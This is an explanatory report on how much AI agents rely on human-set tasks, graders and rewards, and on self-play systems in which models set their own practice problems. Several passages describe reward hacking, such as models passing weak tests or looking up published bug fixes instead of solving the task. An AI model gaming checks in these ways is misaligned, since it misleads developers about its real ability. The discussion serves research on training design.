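# How far AI agents depend on human-set tasks, demonstrations and rewards, and whether they could grow without them

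## What would it mean for an agent to learn on its own?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. It reads the state of an environment, uses a tool to act on it, reads the result and repeats this for many steps. The environment might be a web browser, a folder of code or a video game. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

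Agents improve through training, or by building up notes and programs they can reuse. Either way, the system needs a signal of whether it is improving. This signal can be a task list, a worked solution, a reward, a test, or a rule for choosing between versions, and people supply it for most agents. Researchers have tried having models supply parts of it instead. They often describe the results as "autonomous" or "self-improving", though the amount of human input varies widely.

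### How a language model learns

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous, mostly human-written collection. Developers call any later training "post-training." According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from bigger models alone.

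The simplest kind of post-training is fine-tuning on demonstrations. A person or a stronger model writes a worked solution, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. This is imitation, so it requires an existing solution.

Reinforcement learning does without the solution. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt earns a number called a reward, and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely. In the version that developers used for chat assistants, the reward comes from a second model that has learned which of two answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, replaced that second model with a function that checks the answer and pays a fixed reward if it is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

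$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\; y\sim\pi}\,[\,v(q,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $q$ is a task from the set $D$, $y$ is the model's attempt and $v$ is the check. The subtracted term keeps the model close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how tightly. Human choices enter mainly through the task set, which somebody assembles, and the check, which somebody writes.

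A verifier checks whether an agent's output is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual kinds: unit tests for code, proof checkers and symbolic algebra for mathematics, database lookups for facts, and wins and losses for games. A model can also act as the judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) rightly credits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with removing the subjectivity and cost of collecting human preferences, but a verifier can still be wrong. For example, a program may pass weak tests without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

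For agents, a verifier usually has to inspect the environment as well as the answer. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires at least that the verifier return 0 in the starting state and 1 in a reference state where the task is complete. Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the setup and the reward have to agree. *UI-Mate* automated this work, then added a separate stage to stress-test the verifiers, since a verifier can meet the 0-and-1 condition and still not test what the instruction meant.

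A curriculum is the choice and order of practice tasks. It matters in RLVR because the widely used algorithm GRPO scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the reward. Someone or something therefore has to keep supplying tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

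A skill is a stored procedure, in text or code, that an agent can load for later tasks. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such skills, defines one as a tuple $(C, \pi, T, R)$, where $C$ is the condition for when the skill applies, $\pi$ is the policy for what to do, $T$ is the condition for when to stop, and $R$ is the interface through which the agent or another skill can call it. Saving a skill doesn't change the model's weights, so an agent can improve this way without training in the ordinary sense.

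### Five questions about any learning system

Asking whether a system learns "on its own" rarely gets a useful answer, because people can be absent from one part of the process but involved in all the others. Asking about each part separately is more useful.

1. Who picks the tasks?
2. Who shows solutions?
3. Who judges the attempts?
4. Who decides what is kept, whether that means an attempt, a program or a whole version of the model?
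5. Where did the prior knowledge and the environment come from?

In a standard run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), people or a pipeline they built pick the tasks. Nobody shows the model solutions during the reinforcement learning, though earlier fine-tuning often included them. People write the verifier, and an algorithm reinforces whatever the verifier rewards. The model's prior knowledge comes from human text.

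Each of the five questions can be read in two ways: whether a person still does the step each time it comes up, or whether a person had any hand in how the step works. It is fairly easy to automate a step so that no one has to do it each time, but much harder to remove people's influence on how it works. One early and influential agent shows the difference clearly.

### Voyager, an agent that set its own tasks

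In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 control of a character in Minecraft, a survival and building game with no fixed end goal. Their abstract describes an agent that explores, gains skills and makes discoveries "without human intervention". They also published their prompts, so readers can check how far that description holds.

GPT-4 first proposes a task, such as mining some iron ore. Given a different prompt, it then writes a JavaScript program to do the task. The game runs the program and returns error messages and a log of what happened. A separate instance of GPT-4 judges from the character's state whether the task succeeded. If it failed, this instance adds a critique and GPT-4 rewrites the program, for up to four rounds. A program that passes goes into a library, where later programs can call it, but GPT-4's weights never change.

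Voyager found 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, 3.3 times as many as the competing agents. It reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, a popular agent program at the time, and was the only system to make a diamond tool, though it did so in only one of three runs. Three runs per method is not many, and the team had to adapt the competitors, which were designed for text tasks, to the game.

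**Tasks.** GPT-4 chooses each of Voyager's tasks after reading the character's inventory, its surroundings and its record of successes and failures. But the researchers wrote the overall goal, "to discover as many diverse things as possible", and eight rules for choosing tasks. The next task should be novel, not too hard, and written in a format such as "Mine [quantity] [block]". The rules forbid digging shelters, even at night, because the character is supposed to keep exploring. The sample answer in the prompt, obtaining a wood log, is a sensible first task. The researchers also add information about nearby creatures to the prompt only after five completed tasks, and about health and hunger only after fifteen, so that the agent begins with basics.

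To see what this curriculum contributed, the team replaced it with random choices from 101 items that Voyager had already shown it could obtain. The number of items found fell by 93%. Since every item was obtainable, the drop probably came from the order of the tasks. A hand-written curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, but this is weaker evidence because its ten steps all led to a single diamond, while the score counted how many different items were found.

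Wang and colleagues list Voyager as using no demonstrations, and it did not train on recordings of human play. But its coding prompt contains working functions that the researchers wrote for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting and fighting. These functions serve partly as examples of how to use the game's programming interface, and the researchers instruct GPT-4 to prefer them to lower-level commands. The agent can kill a pig with one function call, but it has to work out how to combine such calls into longer programs.

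The GPT-4 judge replaces a hand-coded test for every new task. Removing it cut the item count by 73%, the largest loss from removing any one type of feedback. The judge works from examples that people wrote, some of which use rough proxies, such as rotten flesh in the inventory as proof of a killed zombie or a full hunger bar as proof of a meal. Flesh left over from an earlier fight would presumably pass too. The judge also sometimes failed to accept spider string as evidence of a beaten spider.

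Voyager picks its own tasks, but only from those its judge can check. The judge cannot see the screen, so one of GPT-4's eight rules for the curriculum is to avoid all placing, building, planting and trading tasks.

**Retention.** A program enters the library once the judge passes it, and no person reviews the entries. The researchers chose that admission rule and the retrieval method, which finds the five stored programs whose descriptions best match the new situation. The library made little difference early on, when Voyager reached stone tools in about 11 iterations with it and 9 without it. Later, the version without a library tended to plateau, and it never made a diamond tool. In a fresh world with unfamiliar tasks, that version needed 26 to 36 iterations on average in its successful attempts, while the full system needed 18 to 21.

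**Prior knowledge and environment.** The human contribution is hardest to separate out here. GPT-4 already knew a lot about Minecraft from pretraining, and Wang and colleagues say that the curriculum draws on this knowledge. The full system's item count was 5.7 times higher than that of a version in which the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the code while GPT-4 still proposed tasks and judged the results. The environment also made progress easier. Minecraft's designers arranged its tools in a sequence from wood to diamond, so there is usually a next tool to make. When crafting fails, functions that the team wrote list the missing materials in plain English. If the character dies, it comes back with its inventory intact.

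The phrase "without human intervention" is accurate about the runs, since nobody stepped in while the agent played, but it would be a poor description of the system's design.

### Is autonomous skill discovery still rare?

Voyager dates from 2023, but in February 2026 Jiang and colleagues concluded that fully autonomous discovery of skills "remains rare". They write that many systems are advertised as learning autonomously, but most rely on a predefined curriculum, demonstrations or an explicit reward. Even systems designed for exploration typically need some human guidance to define progress. AppAgent, for example, finds reusable procedures for phone apps by watching users demonstrate them.

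This is based on a structured search of six databases, which produced about 180 candidate papers. The authors kept 65 and studied 24 systems in depth. They don't count how many systems pass or fail a test of full autonomy, so "rare" is their judgement from reading this material. They acknowledge they may have missed industry systems with little public documentation.

The dates matter more, because the conclusion is dated 2026 but rests on evidence about a year older. The search for work on LLM agents ran from January 2020 to February 2025, and most of the systems come from 2023 and 2024. This evidence predates most of the experiments that now bear on the question, including Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which a model sets its own practice problems. The only later work included is SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark that compares skills written by people with skills that models write for themselves.

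*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (August 2026) sorts systems on a scale from autonomous reinforcement learning to manual authoring, so the autonomous end now has its own category. Such labels still need checking against the five questions. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that explores without waiting for a user's request, but it chooses what to explore with a scoring formula that its designers wrote, with terms for breadth, depth, utility and innovation. In the introduction to *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) write that even the most recent agents ordinarily gain new abilities through demonstrations, engineered rewards or task-specific training. Although this remark is not a survey result, it suggests that Jiang and colleagues' claim is still a reasonable description of ordinary practice, but it is much weaker evidence about what is possible.

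### What counts as open-ended

An agent that chose its own tasks forever might only repeat itself, or produce endless variety of no interest to anyone. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition meant to exclude both cases. A system is open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

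They call the things artifacts, and these can be game strategies, designs, papers or successive versions of an agent. The observer watches the first $t$ artifacts and builds a statistical model from them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error that this model makes in predicting a later artifact, number $T$. Novelty is the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

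If the observer stops learning at any point, there is always something further ahead that they would predict even less well. Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An observer who has seen more of the history can better predict any given artifact. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a student who follows another laboratory's papers. A more surprising paper always follows, but reading the earlier ones helps the student anticipate it.

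Endless repetition fails the test. If an agent builds the same tower every day, an observer who has seen it once can predict every later tower perfectly. Later towers never become harder to predict, and seeing more of them can't improve the observer's predictions.

Television static is a less obvious case, which fails on novelty even though every frame is different and no one can predict it. An observer can learn that the pixels follow a uniform random distribution. After that, the remaining error is pure chance and stays the same for all future frames, whereas novelty in this sense requires the expected error to keep rising. If somebody keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the system fails on learnability because earlier channels carry no information about the next one.

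Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is open-ended to expert human players, who can learn from its games and still lose to later versions, but it would never surprise an observer who already knew the perfect strategy. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended. A language model trained once on a fixed dataset is not open-ended to any observer who can model that dataset. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses the same definition and places agents with memory, or with some ability to modify themselves, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones.

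Voyager probably belongs somewhere on that continuum too. Hughes and colleagues cite it as an early example of self-improvement built on a language model. But 160 iterations is a short run, and Minecraft has a finite number of items, so an observer who only counts items would eventually find nothing new.

The definition doesn't require agents to get better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring information that improves its performance. They propose measuring the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. They apply this to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks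 an action and receives a reward. With a finite set of actions $A$, identifying the best one takes at most $\log|A|$ units of information, so such an environment cannot be open-ended, however much else there is to discover in it. Their definition ties open-endedness to improvement by assuming a reward, which a person still has to define for most agents.

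## How much of frontier agents' training is written by people?

Voyager's designers wrote one goal and one set of prompts for one game. Companies that sell general-purpose agents need practice tasks for code, websites, spreadsheets and other work, and they need harder tasks as models master the old ones. They still pay people to write many of these tasks, and the firms that supply the tasks grew quickly in 2026. Models also write much of the material, at least at developers that publish their methods. The biggest companies don't disclose the proportions, so outsiders can't give an overall percentage, but there is good evidence about which parts of a task people write and which parts models now write.

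### One task from start to finish

In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One of their examples, a copy of the rental site Airbnb, can be used to trace a task from beginning to end.

Someone first builds the environment, in this case a simulated website with realistic listings, prices and filters. The agent receives a structured description of each page and acts by clicking on elements or typing into fields. One such site can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often hold a single task each, because setting up another software project takes little effort.

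A task writer then adds a prompt and a grader. The prompt might ask for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and the grader checks the agent's final answer. For work with no single right answer, such as a set of slides, a model can grade the attempt against a rubric, a written list of what good work should contain.

The grader has to withstand cheating before anyone trains a model on the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named reward hacking as their main quality concern. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might search for a published solution or look through later versions of the project that already contain the fix. One founder said that closing such loopholes takes "many many iterations". Preventing reward hacking remains a top priority even though models became less prone to it over the preceding year.

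The developer also checks the difficulty by having a model attempt the task many times. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible. A second person can show that it is possible by solving it without seeing the answer.

Training then repeats a cycle of attempts, grading and weight updates, and the task gets easier for the model. Once the model passes around 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. Developers can also fine-tune models on the successful attempts, so a task written for reinforcement learning can supply demonstrations too.

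### Why the difficulty needs tuning

The reason for these thresholds lies in GRPO, the algorithm that scores each attempt against others at the same task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the group's mean reward is 0.25. Each attempt's score is its own reward minus that mean:

$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8).$$

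The two passes score $1 - 0.25 = +0.75$ and the six failures score $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. The update makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this subtraction. Other versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, which here would change the scores to about $+1.73$ and $-0.58$.

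If all eight attempts pass, the mean is 1, and if all eight fail, it is 0. Either way, every score is 0, so the developer has paid for eight attempts that provide no training signal.

For a task with pass rate $p$, and assuming independent attempts, the chance that a group of $G$ contains both a pass and a failure is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

At a pass rate of 2%, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain any signal. With groups of 64, about 73% do, which is why hard tasks need many more attempts. At a pass rate of 95%, about a third of groups of eight are still useful. At 70%, 94% are useful, so a developer who drops a task at that point is giving up usable signal, probably because the same computation would teach the model more on a harder task.

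A fixed set of well-chosen tasks becomes less useful during training because the model's pass rates change. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, expecting some of the 0% tasks to become learnable after more training steps. People choose these thresholds, but software can measure the pass rates and switch the tasks. The training run in *Avalon-M1* (2026) sampled more often from environments where the model was making progress. Self-play researchers go further and reward a model for proposing tasks of suitable difficulty.

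### The trade in tasks and rubrics

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a typical task costs $200 to $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, though this is rare. A simple replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays roughly four to five times as much.

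For comparison, Mechanize, a company that sells software engineering environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation per task during reinforcement learning. A cheap task with a broken grader could waste all of that. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it were spent on the environments themselves. That budget is still small compared with the roughly $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

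Software engineers usually build the environment, and specialists supply the tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe doctors, lawyers and finance professionals who design tasks, write expected solutions, specify the reward and sometimes grade the model's answers. In January 2026, people still wrote most grading rubrics, although a few companies were trying to have models write them. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copies of websites to develop and train its ChatGPT Agent and could reuse them for later models.

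The clearest example of how large this business has become is Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits specialists to write tasks and graders and to evaluate models. It had $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

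Growth seems to have continued after June. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised gross revenue, which projects a recent rate over a full year, reached $3 billion at the end of October, up from $2 billion in June and $760 million at the end of 2025. In November Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion, and wrote that its network had more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Another report by The Information put annualised revenue from AI training at Mercor's competitor Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January.

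Slator's *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market* estimates that organisations will spend about $9.3 billion on outside data and data services for AI in 2026. That figure covers much more than tasks for agents, including datasets, specialised platforms and help with deployment. Mercor's revenue also comes from evaluation and grading answers as well as new practice tasks, so it can't be converted into a number of tasks. But it does show that model developers still find it worthwhile to pay for human expertise on a large scale. They may be paying for even more than vendors' accounts suggest, because several have been building their own teams to do this work.

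Companies that sell environments describe them as scarce. When Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications, Foody argued that models can now learn almost any task that someone can clearly define and score, and that the shortage is now of places to practise. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, explains that Mercor's experts write the tasks and verifiers, and Deeptune provides the simulated software. Foody stood to gain from this argument, but Barber and Denain also conclude that creating tasks and environments has become a key bottleneck. One founder of an environment company told them that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and controlling quality is hard. A researcher at one of the newer AI laboratories described motivating contractors and checking their work as the "grunt work".

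### How much of this models can build

Training tasks are easiest to create automatically from software projects. Programmers often record a bug as an "issue" and then submit the fix as a "pull request", a proposed change that other people review. If the pull request includes tests, it and the issue provide nearly everything a training task needs. The issue becomes the prompt, the tests become the grader, and the accepted fix shows that a solution exists.

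Kourabi and Patel use SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, to explain the process. It starts from about 450,000 pull requests. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. Software then runs the tests before and after the human fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, and afterwards all the failing tests must pass and nothing that worked may break. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5%. Another system, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each project by having a model introduce bugs into working code and keeping those that break at least one test.

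For V3.2, DeepSeek applied the pull-request method to millions of issues and used an agent to install the software and run the tests. Its report is unusually useful because it gives the number of tasks of each kind and describes the environment separately from the prompt.

| Kind of task in DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tasks | Environment | Prompt |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Model-generated |
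| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems with a code notebook | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Model-generated | Model-generated |

These add up to 85,267 tasks. Models generated about 64% of the prompts, but only 5% of the tasks ran in environments that a model had built. The rest used real search services, coding tools and notebooks. Whether this training counts as mostly synthetic therefore depends on whether one looks at the prompts or the environments.

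The search questions show how far prompt writing can be automated. An agent picks an obscure subject from a large collection of web pages, explores it with search tools and writes a question with an answer. Several differently configured agents then try to answer the question. Another agent checks all the answers, and the pipeline keeps the question only if the original answer is right and all the others are wrong. This tests both difficulty and correctness without a person solving each question.

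For the general tasks, the agent starts with a category, such as planning a travel itinerary. It collects or generates data, stores it in a database and writes tools for consulting it. It then writes a simple task, a program that solves the task and another that verifies the solution. It makes the task harder step by step, adding tools as needed. In DeepSeek's published example, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and the budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of the hotel. A good plan is hard to find, but a program can quickly check whether a proposed plan obeys the rules.

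DeepSeek had V3.2 practise on the resulting tasks and kept only those with a non-zero pass@100, meaning at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. This left 1,827 environments. The filter removes tasks that the model cannot solve at all, but it cannot prove that the verifier tests what the prompt asks for. When the agent's solution fails the verifier it wrote, the agent may rewrite either program until the solution passes. The agent could then build the same misreading of the task into both programs, and an attempt that repeats it would pass.

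Other developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have reported similar methods. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 verifiable environments, built automatically from real software issues in thousands of projects and nine programming languages. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent in about 120,000 environments and using both real and synthetic data in the wider training programme. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) also credits large-scale synthesis of coding tasks that software can check.

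Avalon-M1, by contrast, trained in 147 environments. Some developers count every software project with one task as an environment, while others use the word for a whole family of tasks, so Avalon-M1 didn't necessarily have only a thousandth of MiMo's practice material. Its developers made most of its environments themselves and added many public ones partway through training as other groups released them.

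Building environments automatically still produces a lot of waste. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tested 14,399 environments from TMax, a machine-made collection of command-line tasks that Avalon-M1 also drew on. GPT-5.4 first judged each one against quality rubrics, and a capable agent then had to solve it within a fixed budget. About 3,500, roughly a quarter, passed both checks. Some of the rejected tasks may have been sound but too hard for that agent, so the failure rate may overstate the number of defective tasks. Website copies have similar problems. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many people have a model hastily write a buggy clone, which is then useless for training.

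### What people still decide

Automation has changed people's work more than it has removed it. In the DeepSeek pipelines, people don't need to write each prompt or inspect each environment, but they still choose the domains, design the workflow and set the conditions for keeping a task. They also decide what counts as a pass, for instance that a code change must fix the failing tests without breaking others. However, as one researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain, many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are much better engineered.

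The raw material for training also contains a good deal of human work. Programmers wrote the issues, fixes and tests that DeepSeek used, which supplied the problem, a solution and the check for each task. No one commissioned these tasks. The programmers were trying to improve their software, and most probably never thought of their work as training data. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems that automate more of this work. For example, Scale-SWE uses separate agents to build the environment, create the tests and write the problem statement, while CLI-Gym has agents break a working computer setup to create something to repair. But these methods usually begin with software, documents or tasks that already exist.

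DeepSeek has also reduced the human role in grading. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the model itself as the judge instead of a separate reward model, which needs extensive human labelling. The model grades against rubrics, and DeepSeek says this approach needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". But DeepSeek still trained each of the specialist models it later combined into V4 with prompts and reward signals chosen for that model's field.

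### What the laboratories keep private

Developers treat their training tasks as trade secrets. Many vendors sell under exclusive contracts, and confidentiality is one reason laboratories bring the work in-house. Even the sellers don't always know how their products are used. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say whether customers used an environment for reinforcement learning or to produce demonstrations. Kourabi and Patel infer from public methods that the leading laboratories probably combine mined pull requests with synthetic bugs.

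Open-weight developers disclose more, but not enough to reconstruct their training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviewed reports on Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2 and concluded that synthetic data forms the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. It also found that the developers had released neither the synthetic datasets nor detailed instructions for making them. Such reports may also omit purchased tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that the data company Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, the makers of Kimi and GLM, and that its environments did much to improve both model families. In late November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor was seeking Chinese model developers as clients.

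Training material labeled "human-written" may be partly the work of AI models. One researcher asked how a buyer can be sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, but he doesn't give a breakdown of what the models do. An expert might also write a rubric from a model's draft, or correct a task that a model invented.

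Even with full access to the task lists, counting tasks would be a poor way to measure how much people contribute to training. A $2,000 task from a surgeon and an automatically generated search question each count as one task, but a developer may run one far more often than the other, and the model may learn very different things from them. Training the same model with and without the expert-written tasks would give a better answer, and the companies that buy those tasks are best placed to try it.

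## Can a model set its own practice tasks?

In DeepSeek's pipelines, models wrote most of the prompts by following a procedure people had designed. Self-play can also train a model to write better tasks. A proposer writes the tasks, a solver attempts them, and each earns its own reward. The two can be separate copies of a model or a single model given different prompts. If the proposer learns to adjust its tasks as the solver improves, nobody has to keep writing harder ones.

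Go programs have long trained by playing against themselves. The rules of Go determine who won, so every game has a reliable result. A model that invents its own mathematics or coding problems has no such rules for judging answers, and it may not have the correct answer to a problem it has written.

### How Absolute Zero works

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) got around this by using the programming language Python to work out the answers. Each task comes from a triplet of a program, an input, and the output that the program returns. For example, a triplet could be a program that squares a number, the input −3 and the output 9. Hiding the program, the input or the output gives three types of task.

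- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, which here is 9.
- In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Python runs the program on whatever the solver suggests, so 3 is as good an answer as −3.
- In induction, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and writes the program. Python also tests the program on pairs that the solver has not seen.

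One model plays both roles, and each round of training has four steps.

1. The model reads some of its earlier triplets and writes a new program and input that should differ from them. For induction, it takes a program from an earlier triplet and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program and records the output, which completes the triplet. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use certain risky software packages, or give different outputs on two runs.
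3. The model attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, using the rewards from both roles.

A model can set itself a programming problem that it cannot yet solve and still get a correct answer to learn from by running the program. Running a program is easy even when predicting what it will do, or reasoning backwards from its output, is hard.

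Zhao and colleagues started with one triplet, whose program returns its input. The base model used it to generate an initial set of tasks before any training. They say the model could have done this without the example.

### What makes a task worth proposing

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate $s$ over several attempts at the task:

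$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. If two succeed, $s$ is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. If seven succeed, the proposer earns 0.125. It earns nothing if all eight succeed, because the task is too easy, or if none do, because the task may be impossible. Either role receives a penalty of 1 for badly formatted output.

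The formula pays the most, 0.875, for a task that the solver gets right exactly once in eight attempts. That might seem to push the proposer towards extremely hard tasks, but such tasks often produce no successes at all and earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the proposer's average reward over $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, meaning the solver gets the task right about a quarter of the time. This fits Zhao and colleagues' aim of encouraging moderate difficulty.

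### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues' main experiments used two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one general and one specialised in code. Qwen2.5-7B is an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The general version's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points, from 27.5 to 38.4. The code version's rose by 15.2 points, from 23.9 to 39.1. Neither practised on any of the benchmarks' problems during this training. By comparison, models that other researchers had trained on human-curated coding tasks improved by an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

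Larger models gained more. Across coding and mathematics combined, code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. These are only three sizes from one family, though. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from a different family, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-curated mathematics problems.

Training on self-made tasks was competitive with training on human-curated ones, but not consistently better. The 7B code model reached a combined average of 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated tasks, a model that used 57,000 examples. The general version averaged 46.8, behind several models trained on curated tasks and almost level with Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model, which averaged 46.7. In mathematics, even the code version scored only 39.1, well below the 45.8 of the best model trained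 on curated problems.

These results date from May 2025 and come from small models. Leading models in late 2026 are far more capable, and the experiments don't show how much such models would gain from the same training.

### Other places to get tasks

Python can check programs, but many useful questions aren't about programs. Later systems kept the proposer and solver but changed the source material for the proposer's tasks.

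In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used two copies of a base model, a proposer to write mathematics problems and a solver to answer them, without running code. In each round, the proposer wrote 8,000 questions and the solver answered each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counted as correct, although it could be wrong. Questions were used for training only if three to seven of the ten answers matched the most common one.

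The proposer's reward is $1 - 2|\hat p - \tfrac12|$, where $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree. The reward peaks at 1 when half the answers agree and is 0.5 when a quarter or three quarters do. The proposer loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score had risen by about 6.5 points.

Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, gave both copies a code interpreter, so the solver could write and run short programs. They also gave the proposer extra reward for tasks that led the solver to use this tool, counting up to four calls. Over three rounds, the average number of tool calls per task rose from 1.65 to 2.60. The first-round solver's pass rate on successive sets of tasks fell from 64% to 51%, so the tasks were getting harder for it. The rise in tool calls is weaker evidence of difficulty, since the reward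 directly encouraged them.

Xia and colleagues report that Agent0 improved Qwen3-8B's average mathematics score by 18%, from 49.2 to 58.2. Giving the model the code interpreter without Agent0's training raised its score to 53.2, so the training accounts for about five of the nine points gained.

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer gets its material from 20,000 documents collected from existing web-based datasets. The model reads a passage, writes a question about it and extracts the answer, then tries to answer the question without seeing the passage. The proposer therefore has information that the solver lacks, even though the same model plays both roles. The questions can cover any subject in the documents, and can be multiple-choice or have a short answer that software can match.

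SPICE rewards the proposer most when half of the solver's attempts succeed. With this method, overall benchmark averages rose by 5.7 to 11.9 points across four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. SPICE also did better than a version in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the questions but did not learn from the solver's results.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) extends self-play to agents that answer questions by searching. The proposer writes questions that take different numbers of steps to answer. Both copies of the model train without human-written questions or answers, but they rely on an external search environment.

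Human examples can also guide the proposer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a system that shows the proposer zero to five labelled examples each time it writes a question. The examples come from a random 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000, so the system has access to about 2,300 or 11,600 labelled items in total.

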